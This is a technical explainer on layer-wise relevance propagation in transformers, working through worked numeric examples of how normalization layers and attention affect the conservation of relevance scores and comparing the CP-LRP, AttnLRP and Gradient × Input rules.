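# Relevance propagation through attention, layer normalization and softmax in transformers

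## Relevance scores and the parts of a transformer they pass through

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It takes the value of that output, such as an image classifier's score for "cat", and distributes it backward through the network, one layer at a time, until every part of the input has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers, and other researchers later applied it to text.

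LRP is harder to apply to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, because the original rules do not fit some of their operations. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or small patches of an image. Attention mixes information between tokens, using weights that sum to 1. A function called the softmax computes these weights from scores. Normalization layers rescale each token's vector by a measure of the vector's size. LRP variants for transformers differ mainly in how they handle these operations.

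### What a relevance score measures

A token's relevance is the part of one output value, for one particular input, that the method attributes to that token. It has the same units as the output. If a model's logit for a class (its output for that class before any final softmax) is 8 and a word has relevance 2, the method attributes a quarter of the logit to that word. Relevance can also be negative. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that a word can contribute for or against a text classifier's decision, or have almost no effect on it.

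Relevance scores are computed for a chosen output, and the same sentence gets different scores for different outputs. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, computed scores for the difference between the logits of a singular and a plural verb to find out why a model preferred one to the other.

Relevance differs from sensitivity, which is the derivative of the output with respect to an input and measures how much the output would change if that input changed slightly. An input of 0 with a weight of 5 has a derivative of 5, but its relevance is 0 because it adds nothing to the present output.

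### Conservation and the ε-rule

LRP rests on a bookkeeping requirement called conservation: the relevance leaving a layer must sum to the relevance that entered it. If this holds at every layer, the scores of the input tokens sum to the output f(x):

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j (upper layer) = Σ_i R_i (layer below) = … = Σ R (input)

Conservation sets the scale of the scores but constrains them only weakly. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x = (3, 2), with weights (2, −1) and no bias (a constant that a neuron may add to its sum). The inputs contribute 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × (−1) = −2, so the output is 4. Splitting this 4 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives scores of 3 and 1. These add up to the output, but the second input receives a positive score even though it lowered the output. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that many splits satisfy conservation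 and that some of them make no sense as explanations.

The basic rule for linear layers keeps the signs. Let w_ij be the weight from input i to output j, b_j the bias, and z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j the output. The ε-rule is then

R_i = Σ_j [ x_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] · R_j

Each output passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The small positive number ε prevents division by zero. With ε close to 0, the neuron in the example above assigns 6 to its first input and −2 to its second. Inside a deep network, a neuron's relevance usually differs from its activation. If later layers had assigned this neuron a relevance of 10, its inputs would get 15 and −5.

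Some relevance can be lost between a neuron and its inputs. If the neuron has a bias of 1, its output and its relevance are both 5, but the inputs still receive 6 and −2, which sum to 4. The bias absorbs the remaining 1. A large ε has a similar effect. With ε = 1 and no bias, the inputs receive 4.8 and −1.6, and 0.8 disappears. In practice ε is tiny, and the bias is less of a problem than it seems because it can be treated as an extra input with its own share.

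For this neuron, relevance also matches the leave-one-out score, which is the drop in the output when an input is set to zero. Removing the first input lowers the output from 4 to −2, a score of 6, and removing the second raises it from 4 to 6, a score of −2. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two quantities coincide in purely linear networks. They can differ once inputs are multiplied together. If the output is 3 × 4 = 12, removing either factor reduces it to 0, so each factor has a leave-one-out score of 12. These scores sum to 24, but a method that conserves relevance must assign scores that sum to 12, so it cannot reproduce them.

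### Gradient × Input as a relevance rule

Gradient × Input is a simpler method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. It needs one ordinary backward pass. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) writes the method as a layer-by-layer relevance rule, even though it seems to have no propagation rules, and uses that form to find where it fails.

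Let x_i be the inputs of some layer and y_j its outputs. The chain rule gives

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) (∂f/∂y_j)

Gradient × Input also defines a relevance for the outputs, R(y_j) = y_j · ∂f/∂y_j, so one can replace ∂f/∂y_j with R(y_j)/y_j. Multiplying both sides by x_i then yields

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) (x_i/y_j) R(y_j)

with the convention that 0/0 = 0. In a linear layer ∂y_j/∂x_i is just the weight w_ij, and the formula becomes the ε-rule with ε = 0. On linear layers, then, Gradient × Input and basic LRP are the same method.

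The useful part is that one can now test any layer separately, by checking whether Σ_i R(x_i) equals Σ_j R(y_j). Summing the rule over the inputs shows that the layer multiplies the relevance of each output y_j by the factor

(Σ_i x_i · ∂y_j/∂x_i) / y_j

Conservation holds if this factor is 1, as it is for a linear layer without bias. For a product y = x_1 x_2 the factor is 2, so the total relevance doubles from output to inputs. For a ratio such as y = x_1/(x_1 + x_2) the factor is 0, so the total relevance drops to 0. Doubling all the inputs shows which case applies, because the linear output then doubles, the product quadruples, and the ratio doesn't change.

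These errors do not cancel out in a whole model. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the Gradient × Input scores with the output being explained for each example in two transformers. In the one that classified handwritten digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs, so the scores were not shares of the output. They identified attention heads and LayerNorm, a common normalization layer, as the places where conservation breaks.

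### One transformer block, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Each token enters as a vector (512 numbers in the paper's base model) and passes through a stack of blocks with the same structure. A typical block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

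Attention starts with three learned matrices that turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token and divides by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key. The results are the attention scores. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the attention weights: positive numbers that sum to 1 for each query. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation is

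Z = QKᵀ/√d_k,  A = softmax(Z),  O = AV

A model that writes text from left to right also masks later tokens. It sets their attention scores to −∞ before the softmax, so their weights are 0 and they contribute nothing to the output.

An attention head is one such computation. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues runs eight heads in parallel, joins their outputs and applies another learned matrix. A residual connection then adds the result to the vector that entered the attention part.

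The normalization layer comes next. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply a learned scale to each entry, and LayerNorm also adds a learned shift. The original transformer normalizes after each residual addition, while GPT-2 and many later models normalize before the attention and feed-forward parts.

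The feed-forward layer consists of two linear maps with a simple nonlinearity between them, max(0, z) in the original transformer, and has its own residual connection. The nonlinearity causes little difficulty for LRP because each output depends on only one input, so relevance does not have to be divided among several. After the last block, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits.

How relevance propagates through a step depends on whether the step combines its input only with learned weights, which stay fixed after training, or with other quantities that the model has computed from the same input.

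| Step | Computation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values | vector × learned matrix | linear |
| Attention scores | query · key / √d_k | multiplies two computed quantities |
| Softmax | exp(score) / sum of all exp(score) | exponentiates, then divides by a computed quantity |
| Weighted sum of values | Σ weight × value | multiplies two computed quantities |
| Joining the heads | vector × learned matrix | linear |
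| Residual connection | old vector + new vector | linear |
| Normalization layer | vector / measure of its own size | divides by a computed quantity |
| Feed-forward layer | two learned matrices, max(0, z) between them | linear, apart from a one-number nonlinearity |

The ε-rule covers the linear rows. It assigns all the relevance to the input and none to the weight, which is reasonable when the weight is the same for every input. In the weighted sum of values, both factors depend on the input, so it is less obvious which should receive the relevance. The two main proposals handle this differently. CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights and the normalization scale as constants. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys.

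*HiLRP* (2026) uses a similar classification to cover many other designs. It sorts the steps of attention into linear maps, products, normalization or gating, and aggregation. It argues that one conserving rule for each class is enough for any attention mechanism built from these steps, because relevance is still conserved when layers are chained. That seems right for conservation, but scores can add up correctly and still have the wrong signs, as in the two-input neuron, so a rule needs some further justification.

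### A toy attention head

A very small attention head is enough to show what each rule does. It has one query and two tokens, and its values are single numbers instead of vectors. The attention scores are (ln 3, 0). Their exponentials are 3 and 1, which sum to 4, so the attention weights are (0.75, 0.25). The values are (2, 4), and the output is

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5

No further layers follow, so 2.5 is also the value to be explained.

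### Why an attention map does not explain an output

A picture of the attention weights is the easiest explanation of a transformer to produce, but it can misrepresent how each token affects the output. In the toy head, the first token has three times the weight of the second, 0.75 against 0.25, but their terms in the weighted sum are much closer, at 1.5 and 1.0. If the first token is deleted, the softmax puts all the weight on the second and the output rises from 2.5 to 4, so the first token was lowering the output even though it had most of the attention.

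Real models show the same gap between weight and contribution. Many have attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of the attention almost regardless of content. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied sinks among the image tokens of models that take both pictures and text. In the four models that had strong sinks and attended over the full input in every layer, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. Editing the sinks' keys to remove this attention changed accuracy by at most three percentage points.

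One cannot simply ignore sinks, though. In the Gemma-4 models, most of whose layers attend only within a sliding window, Zhang and colleagues found image sinks with values of ordinary size that dominated the output of their layers. A sink's influence depends on its value vector, which an attention map leaves out. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink has little influence if its value vector is small but can dominate if it is large. The vector's direction also matters, as *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports sinks whose value vectors point against those of the other tokens and partly cancel their contributions.

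Correcting an attention map for the values would still not make it specific to a particular output. The attention weights in a given forward pass are the same whether one is explaining the logit for "positive" or the logit for "negative", and since they are never below zero, they cannot mark a token as evidence against a class. They also describe only the attention layer, while research cited by Achtibat and colleagues locates much of a language model's factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace tokens back to the input, still omits the values and the feed-forward layers.

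None of this proves that relevance scores do better. That depends on their faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect what determines the model's output. The usual check is a perturbation test, which removes tokens in order of relevance, often by replacing them with a neutral placeholder, and records how the output changes. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first and barely change when the least relevant are removed first. The test is imperfect, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge, because a sentence full of placeholders may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the result can depend on the choice of placeholder.

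## Normalization layers with the scale held constant

Normalization breaks conservation most severely. Gradient × Input cancels almost all the relevance that reaches a LayerNorm or RMSNorm layer. CP-LRP and AttnLRP both treat the number that the layer divides by as a constant. This restores conservation but ignores how a large entry in a token's vector shrinks all the other entries.

### Why relevance vanishes

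Doubling every entry of the input to a normalization layer leaves the output unchanged, as with the ratio x_1/(x_1 + x_2). The sum of the Gradient × Input scores, Σ x_i · ∂y/∂x_i, is the rate at which y changes when all the entries grow in proportion, so here it is zero. Individual entries can still get sizable scores, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

The cancellation is not quite exact, because the layer adds a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. (This ε is part of the model and has nothing to do with the ε-rule.) Ali and colleagues worked out how much relevance remains. They split the core of LayerNorm into a centering step, x̃_i = x_i − mean, and a rescaling step, y_i = x̃_i/√(ε + Var). Centering conserves relevance, since doubling x doubles x̃. For the rescaling step the derivative is

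∂y_j/∂x̃_i = δ_ij/√(ε + Var) − x̃_i x̃_j / (N (ε + Var)^{3/2})

where N is the number of entries and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The term with δ_ij is an entry's direct effect on its own output, and the other term is its effect through the vector's size. Multiplying by x̃_i and summing over i turns the direct term into y_j and the size term into −y_j · Var/(ε + Var). The layer therefore passes on

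Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) · Σ_j R(y_j)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about one millionth of the relevance remains. The layer normalizes each token separately, so each token's total relevance falls to nearly zero.

The vector x = (3, 2, 1) illustrates the cancellation. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 0.816, so the normalized vector is (1.22, 0, −1.22), ignoring ε. Suppose we want to explain the first normalized entry, 1.22.

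| Method | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 2 | x₃ = 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.61 | −0.82 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gradient × Input, constant scale | 2.45 | −0.82 | −0.41 | 1.22 |

Plain Gradient × Input gives x₁ only 0.61 because raising x₁ also raises the standard deviation, which offsets part of the increase in the output. Raising x₃ raises the mean, which lowers the output, but it also reduces the standard deviation, which raises the output by slightly more, so the score is positive. Holding the scale constant removes the effect of the standard deviation, and the score of x₃ becomes negative. The score of x₂ is the same in both rows because x₂ equals the mean, where a small change does not affect the standard deviation.

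### The rules for LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ali and colleagues treat α = 1/√(ε + Var) as a constant. Here "constant" means the value that α took for this token in this forward pass, so different tokens have different constants. LayerNorm then becomes a linear layer, y = αCx, where the matrix C with entries δ_ij − 1/N subtracts the mean. The ε-rule with ε = 0 gives

R(x_i) = Σ_j [ x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / Σ_k x_k (δ_kj − 1/N) ] · R(y_j)

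The factor α cancels, and the denominator is x_j minus the mean. In the example only y₁ has relevance, and its denominator is 3 − 2 = 1. The three inputs receive 3 × 2/3 × 1.22 = 2.45, 2 × (−1/3) × 1.22 = −0.82 and 1 × (−1/3) × 1.22 = −0.41, as in the table. Ali and colleagues describe N as the number of tokens, but in a standard transformer the mean runs over the entries of one token's vector, so N has to be the length of that vector.

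RMSNorm does not subtract a mean. Once its scale is constant, each output depends on one input only, and that input gets everything:

R(x_i) = R(y_i)

This is the identity rule. In LayerNorm it applies to the division but not the centering. Applying it to the whole layer would give scores of (1.22, 0, 0) in the example, which add up correctly but do not reflect that the mean depends on all three entries.

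Ali and colleagues leave the learned scale (gain) and shift (offset) out of their analysis, while Achtibat and colleagues apply the ε-rule to them. The gain makes no difference, since each output still depends on a single entry. The offset absorbs a share of the relevance, like any other bias. Arras and colleagues point out that the token scores add up exactly to the logit only if all the model's biases are set to zero, so setting them to zero is a handy way to check an implementation.

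The division is the only part of the layer that needs a special rule. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the mean subtraction, the gain and the offset can be folded into neighboring linear layers, but the division can't. If the scale is constant and ε = 0 in the ε-rule, folding leaves the token scores unchanged, because the rule then gives the same result as Gradient × Input, which on a chain of linear layers depends only on their combined effect.

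### Normalization before or after the sublayer

The same rule applies wherever the normalization layer sits, but the layer's position determines how plain Gradient × Input fails. The original transformer and BERT normalize after the residual addition, so all relevance passes through the normalization layer and the total collapses at every sublayer.

GPT-2 and the Llama models normalize before each sublayer, and the residual connection bypasses this normalization. They also normalize just before the logits, so the total relevance is already close to zero at the top of the network. Further down, the total can become nonzero again, which is misleading. Suppose a sublayer adds g to its input x, and the sum x + g has a total relevance of zero. If g has a relevance of 5, x receives −5 through the residual connection. The path through the sublayer adds nothing to this total, because the normalization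 at its entrance passes back a total of zero. The more the sublayer contributed to the output, the more negative the total below it becomes.

ALTI-Logit, a method that splits a logit into contributions from each attention and feed-forward sublayer, also treats the standard deviation as a constant. It depends more on the architecture than LRP does. Arras and colleagues extended it to Llama but not to BERT, where normalization after the sublayer would have required a substantial redesign. LRP needs no such change because its rule applies to one layer at a time.

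### Deriving the rule from a Taylor expansion

Ali and colleagues introduced the constant scale as a practical fix. Achtibat and colleagues call it a heuristic and derive it from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by linear terms around a reference point:

f_j(x) = Σ_i J_ji x_i + b_j

J_ji is the derivative of output j with respect to input i at the reference point, and b_j is the remainder, the part of the output that the linear terms do not cover. If the reference point is the actual input, the linear terms are the Gradient × Input scores, and nearly all of a normalization layer's output is in the remainder.

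Achtibat and colleagues use zero as the reference point instead. They write the division as f_j(x) = x_j/g(x), where g is the vector's size. For i ≠ j the derivative is −x_j · (∂g/∂x_i)/g², which is zero when x_j = 0. Only x_j keeps a linear term. Its coefficient is 1/g(0), or 1/√ε if ε is under the square root. (Their proof writes the term as x_j/ε, but the difference does not affect the argument.) They then add the remainder to the same entry:

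R(x_j) = (x_j/√ε + b_j) · R(y_j) / (x_j/√ε + b_j) = R(y_j)

The fraction cancels and leaves the identity rule. It would cancel for any linear term, so it is unclear how much the expansion contributes.

For the two-entry input x = (1, 7), the root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so an RMSNorm layer outputs (0.2, 1.4). With ε = 10⁻⁶, the expansion at zero gives the first output a linear term of 1,000 and a remainder of −999.8, so the linear term is useless as an approximation of 0.2. The table shows how the scores for the first output depend on the reference point and on the treatment of the remainder.

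| Reference point | Remainder | Score of x₁ = 1 | Score of x₂ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | added to x₁ | 0.2 | 0 |
| Zero | split evenly | 500.1 | −499.9 |
| Zero | left out | 1,000 | 0 |
| Actual input | added to x₁ | 0.396 | −0.196 |
| Actual input | split evenly | 0.296 | −0.096 |
| Actual input | left out | 0.196 | −0.196 |

The expansion at zero gives x₂ no linear term, but the score of x₁ falls from 1,000 to 0.2 only because x₁ also receives the remainder. (Dropping the remainder and rescaling the single linear term to 0.2 has the same effect.) The remainder depends heavily on x₂, since the vector's size of 5 comes almost entirely from x₂'s value of 7. Assigning the remainder to x₁ is therefore a choice to give x₂ no score, positive or negative, for its effect on the size.

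The same argument would also justify a clearly bad explanation. For example, f = x₁(1 + x₂²) equals 10 at x = (1, 3), and its Taylor expansion at zero has a linear term only in x₁. If x₁ also receives the remainder, it gets all 10 and x₂ gets nothing, even though setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output to 1. So the derivation shows that the identity rule is compatible with the Taylor framework, but not that it reflects each entry's effect on the output.

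Holding the scale constant has the practical advantage of stability. Achtibat and colleagues explain that distributing a remainder can make the scores explode when an entry with the value 0 receives relevance, because the next step of the backward pass divides by that value. Normalization avoids this because an entry of 0 is still 0 after being divided by the scale. An offset would break this property, so there is good reason to handle it separately.

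### The same rule from a completeness requirement

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, arrive at the constant scale without a Taylor expansion. They require the Gradient × Input scores of the inputs and all the network's biases to sum to the output. Including the biases makes an offset's share of the relevance explicit, so no relevance is lost. They prove that ordinary gradients violate this requirement for quotients and for LayerNorm.

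One solution is to write x/g as the product x · (1/g). When both factors of a product meet the requirement, this method splits the gradient between them, with weights that sum to 1. Because 1/g does not meet the requirement, the method blocks the gradient through it, which is the same as holding g constant.

Completeness alone does not require holding the scale constant. If one multiplies the gradient through x by a and the gradient through 1/g by b, the scores sum to (a − b) · y, so every pair with a − b = 1 conserves relevance. A constant scale corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. With a = 2 and b = 1, the scores in the two-entry example are 0.396 and −0.196, which still add up to 0.2 but give the large entry a negative score for shrinking the small one. The drawback is that the scores are larger and cancel more, and completeness does not determine b. The constant scale is the simplest member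 of this family, but tests have to justify choosing it.

Those tests mostly support holding the scale constant. In the image model EVA2-S, Mehri and colleagues switched off their corrections one at a time and measured how well the scores identified the patches that the prediction depended on. Removing the LayerNorm correction lowered the result from 71.7 to 49.9, the largest drop from removing any single correction. Removing both the LayerNorm and attention corrections gave 61.2, so in this model correcting attention but not LayerNorm was worse than correcting neither. The LayerNorm rule also accounted for most of the improvement in Ali and colleagues' tests.

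### What a constant scale hides

In the two-entry example, the identity rule gives x₂ a relevance of 0 for the first output, even though x₂'s large value reduces that output. If x₂ were 1 instead of 7, the first output would be 1 instead of 0.2.

The rule can even give an entry the wrong sign. In the three-entry example, it assigns −0.41 to x₃, but setting x₃ to zero lowers the output from 1.22 to 1.07, so x₃ was supporting the output, with a leave-one-out score of 0.16. Plain Gradient × Input gives 0.20, close to the leave-one-out score. Arras and colleagues describe the constant standard deviation as a simplifying assumption that gradient methods do not make, although those methods cannot account for the value of the logit.

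The rule leaves out an effect that language models use. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes entropy neurons, a small group in the last feed-forward layer. They have large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that the final matrix, which produces the logits, maps to nearly zero. They lengthen the token's vector, so the last normalization layer divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. The model becomes less confident, but its top prediction rarely changes.

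To measure how much a neuron acts through the normalization scale, Stolfo and colleagues replaced its activation with its average and recorded the change in the model's loss, once with the scale free to change and once with it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the effect at a fixed scale was only a small fraction of the full effect. The team found such neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA2 7B. Holding the scale constant gives these neurons almost no relevance, and the tokens that activate them lose that part of their influence too. This matters more for explaining why a model is confident or unsure than for explaining why one token ranks above another, since rescaling all the logits does not change their order.

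Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that ignoring the rescaling is an advantage. Their method, GIM, makes three changes to the backward pass, one of which is to hold the normalization scale constant. Attention heads and feed-forward layers add their outputs to the same vector. Removing a head tends to shorten this vector, so normalization divides by a smaller number and the contributions of the other components grow to compensate. Edin and colleagues argue that plain gradients underestimate the head's importance because they include this compensation.

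A prediction of what happens when a single head is removed should include the compensation, but a constant scale makes more sense for finding what each part contributed to the actual output. Edin and colleagues draw a similar distinction for their treatment of attention scores.

Their results support the constant scale, with an exception for one of the five models. They removed the constant scale from GIM and tested the token scores on six datasets. On four models, a measure of how far the output falls without the top-ranked tokens got worse in 22 of 24 model-dataset pairs. On Qwen-2.5 3B, it improved on five of the six datasets, but a second measure, which keeps only the top-ranked tokens, was still better with the constant scale on five of six.

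Baroni and colleagues measured the error from holding the scale constant at the last normalization layer. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they estimated its direct contribution to the correct token's logit at a constant scale, then measured the true effect by subtracting the head's output and recomputing the scale. Over 1,000 text sequences, the estimate differed from the true effect by an average of 49% of the true effect's size. Part of this large gap comes from using a leave-one-out test, which scores that conserve relevance cannot match in general. The figure also covers only each head's direct path to the logits, not the scores of input tokens.

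To remove the problem from the model itself, the same team replaced the standard deviation in every LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. The loss of the largest version rose by only about 0.03 on two of three test sets, and in GPT-2 Small the 49% discrepancy fell to zero. But the change disabled three entropy neurons that they checked in GPT-2 Medium, and the modified models were overconfident. The change also did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in activations from another prompt. The lack of improvement suggests that most of that method's error comes from other nonlinear parts of the transformer.

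## Attention with the weights held constant

An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, both of which the model computes from the same input. Gradient × Input credits both in full, so the scores no longer add up to the output. CP-LRP treats the attention weights and the normalization scale as constants, and sends all the relevance through the head to the values. This restores conservation, but a token gets no credit for directing attention to another token.

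### How Gradient × Input miscounts an attention head

The toy head has attention scores (ln 3, 0), weights (0.75, 0.25), values (2, 4) and an output of 2.5. Gradient × Input works backward through the head in three steps.

Attention's weighted sum multiplies weights by values. When each factor receives the full product as its relevance, the values get 1.5 and 1.0 and the weights get the same amounts, which doubles the total from 2.5 to 5.

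The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax to the scores. Raising the score of token i changes the output at the rate A_i (V_i − O), so it raises the output only if the token's value V_i is above the current output O. The rates here are 0.75 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.375 and 0.25 × (4 − 2.5) = 0.375. Multiplying them by the scores, about 1.10 and 0, gives relevances of −0.41 and 0, so the total relevance changes from 2.5 at the weights to −0.41 at the scores.

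Each score is a product of a query and a key, and again both factors receive the full amount. The query gets −0.41, and the two keys together get −0.41. The head passes on a total of 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.68 instead of 2.5.

Ali and colleagues give the general formula in their Proposition 3.1. For each query j, the attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities and compute means and covariances with them. Let Z_j be the attention scores of query j. In the notation used here, the formula is

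Σ R(inputs) = Σ_j R(O_j) + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(Z_j, V) · ∂f/∂O_j

The left side adds up everything that the inputs receive through values, keys and queries. The values are vectors in a real model, so the covariance has one entry for each coordinate. In the toy head ∂f/∂O is 1, and the covariance is the mean of score × value minus the product of the two means:

Cov = 1.648 − 0.824 × 2.5 = −0.41

It counts twice because the query and the keys each receive it.

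Ali and colleagues state the proposition for centered inputs, meaning that the scores and the values both average to zero under every query's weights. This assumption is unnecessary, because the two extra terms in their appendix's general equation, E[(Z − E[Z]) V] and E[Z (V − E[V])], each equal the covariance whatever the averages are. In the toy head, the averages are 0.82 and 2.5, and the formula still gives the right total. The formula does need scores that double when the query's or the key's input doubles. In models that add biases to queries and keys, such as BERT and GPT-2, part of this relevance goes to the biases instead of the tokens.

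The covariance is zero if all the scores are equal or if one token receives all the attention. Otherwise, some covariance is likely because the model computes scores and values from the same token vectors. Its sign depends on what the head attends to. The toy head attends mostly to the token with the lower value, so its total is too small. With the values swapped to (4, 2), the output is 3.5, but Gradient × Input passes on 4.32. Ali and colleagues conclude that some heads get too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

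### The CP-LRP rule

CP-LRP keeps each attention weight at the number it had in this forward pass. The head then becomes a linear layer whose inputs are the values and whose weights are the attention weights, and the ε-rule with ε = 0 applies:

R(V_i) = Σ_j [ A_ji V_i / Σ_k A_jk V_k ] · R(O_j)

The rule applies to each coordinate of the value vectors separately. The sum over j adds up token i's contributions to every token that attended to it. In the toy head, the values receive 1.5 and 1.0, for a total of 2.5.

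Unlike an attention map, the rule can produce negative scores. If the second value were −4 instead of 4, the output would be 0.5, and the tokens would receive 1.5 and −1.0.

The attention weights still affect the result, since a token with more attention gets a larger share of the relevance, but the rule does not explain why each token received its weight. A token's score is the amount the head's output would decrease if the token's value were set to zero and the attention pattern stayed the same.

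An implementation can detach the attention weights and run Gradient × Input as usual. Arras and colleagues prove in their 2025 comparison that this gives the same scores as the explicit rule. It also avoids the rule's division, so it needs no ε to keep a small denominator from inflating the scores.

Ali and colleagues checked conservation in their sentiment and digit classifiers. When they held the attention weights and the normalization scale constant, the relevance scores added up to nearly the output in both models. They attribute the small remaining gaps to biases in the linear layers.

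Holding the attention weights constant is not the only way to conserve relevance. *MambaLRP* (2024) adapts LRP to Mamba, an architecture that multiplies a signal by a gate computed from the same input, and finds that Gradient × Input doubles the relevance there too. It mentions that one can fix this by holding one factor constant, as CP-LRP does, or by holding half of the product constant, which splits the relevance equally between the factors. *MambaLRP* uses the equal split for its gates, and AttnLRP uses it for attention.

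### The precedent in recurrent networks

The idea of crediting only one factor in a product comes from earlier work on LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and store information in memory cells. An LSTM multiplies each signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) assigns all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. It argues that the gate still has an indirect effect, because it influences how much relevance the product receives from the layers above.

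Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, call this the signal-take-all rule and justify it with a Taylor expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero. The gate's activation function never reaches zero, so the product is zero only if the signal is. At that point the gate has its actual value, so its linear term is zero and the signal receives all the relevance.

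The same reasoning fits attention well. The softmax never gives an unmasked token a weight of exactly zero, and the value enters the product linearly, so the expansion has no remainder. But the result depends largely on the reference point, as it did for normalization. Here the reference point is the same head with the value removed and the weights unchanged, so the weights cannot receive any relevance.

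The experiments in the 2019 paper are better evidence. The team trained 50 tiny LSTMs to add two numbers that appeared at varying positions in a sequence, and another 50 to subtract them. The correct explanation is known, because the relevance of each number should rise or fall in line with its value. On addition, the signal-take-all scores correlated above 0.999 with both numbers, while an equal split between gate and signal reached only 0.29 for the first number and 0.51 for the second. On subtraction, only signal-take-all and Gradient × Input gave correlations close to 1 for the first number and −1 for the second.

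They also removed up to five words from each of 1,849 movie-review sentences, in order of relevance. Signal-take-all found the words that mattered about as well as the best other methods, while the equal split and two proportional rules did little better than chance.

These results are evidence against the equal split in LSTMs, but they don't show whether it works in transformers, where AttnLRP combines it with a special rule for the softmax. Signal-take-all also had weaknesses, as its scores on the arithmetic tasks got worse for LSTMs with more memory cells. The team suspects that these networks also used their gates to store the numbers, which signal-take-all would miss because it ignores gates.

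### A token that only directs attention

In a simple example, an attention head picks one of two numbers. The word "first" or "last" supplies the query, which is ln 3 for "first" and −ln 3 for "last". The head attends to two number tokens with keys 1 and −1 and values 10 and 2. With "first", the attention scores are about 1.10 and −1.10, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the output is 9.2. With "last", the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the output is 2.8.

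The table compares three ways of scoring the tokens when the word is "first". For the leave-one-out scores, removing the word means setting its query to 0, which gives both numbers a weight of 0.5. Removing a number leaves all the attention on the other one.

| Method | "first" | Token with value 10 | Token with value 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.58 | 9.79 | 0.99 | 12.36 |
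| Leave-one-out | 3.2 | 7.2 | −0.8 | 9.6 |

CP-LRP traces the head's output of 9.2 back to the values 10 and 2, but it gives no relevance to the word that caused the head to weight 10 more heavily. Gradient × Input gives that word relevance, but its scores add up to 12.36 instead of 9.2.

In a full model, "first" could still receive relevance by other routes, such as its value in a different head. That relevance would reflect what the word adds to the output, but not its role in choosing the number. The keys also receive no relevance through the attention weights, so CP-LRP ignores whatever made a token match the query.

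Gradient × Input would not help if the attention were more concentrated. With a query of 10 instead of ln 3, the first number gets almost all the attention. A small change in the query then has almost no effect, so Gradient × Input gives "first" a score near zero, even though removing the word would still lower the output from 10 to 6. A method needs more than the local derivative of the softmax to find such a token.

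Holding the weights constant can also give a score the wrong sign. In the toy head, CP-LRP gives the first token a score of 1.5, although this token lowers the output overall. The token adds 1.5 through its value but takes attention away from a token with a higher value, and the score includes only the first effect. The token with value 2 in the table is a milder case. It scores 0.2, although removing it would raise the output.

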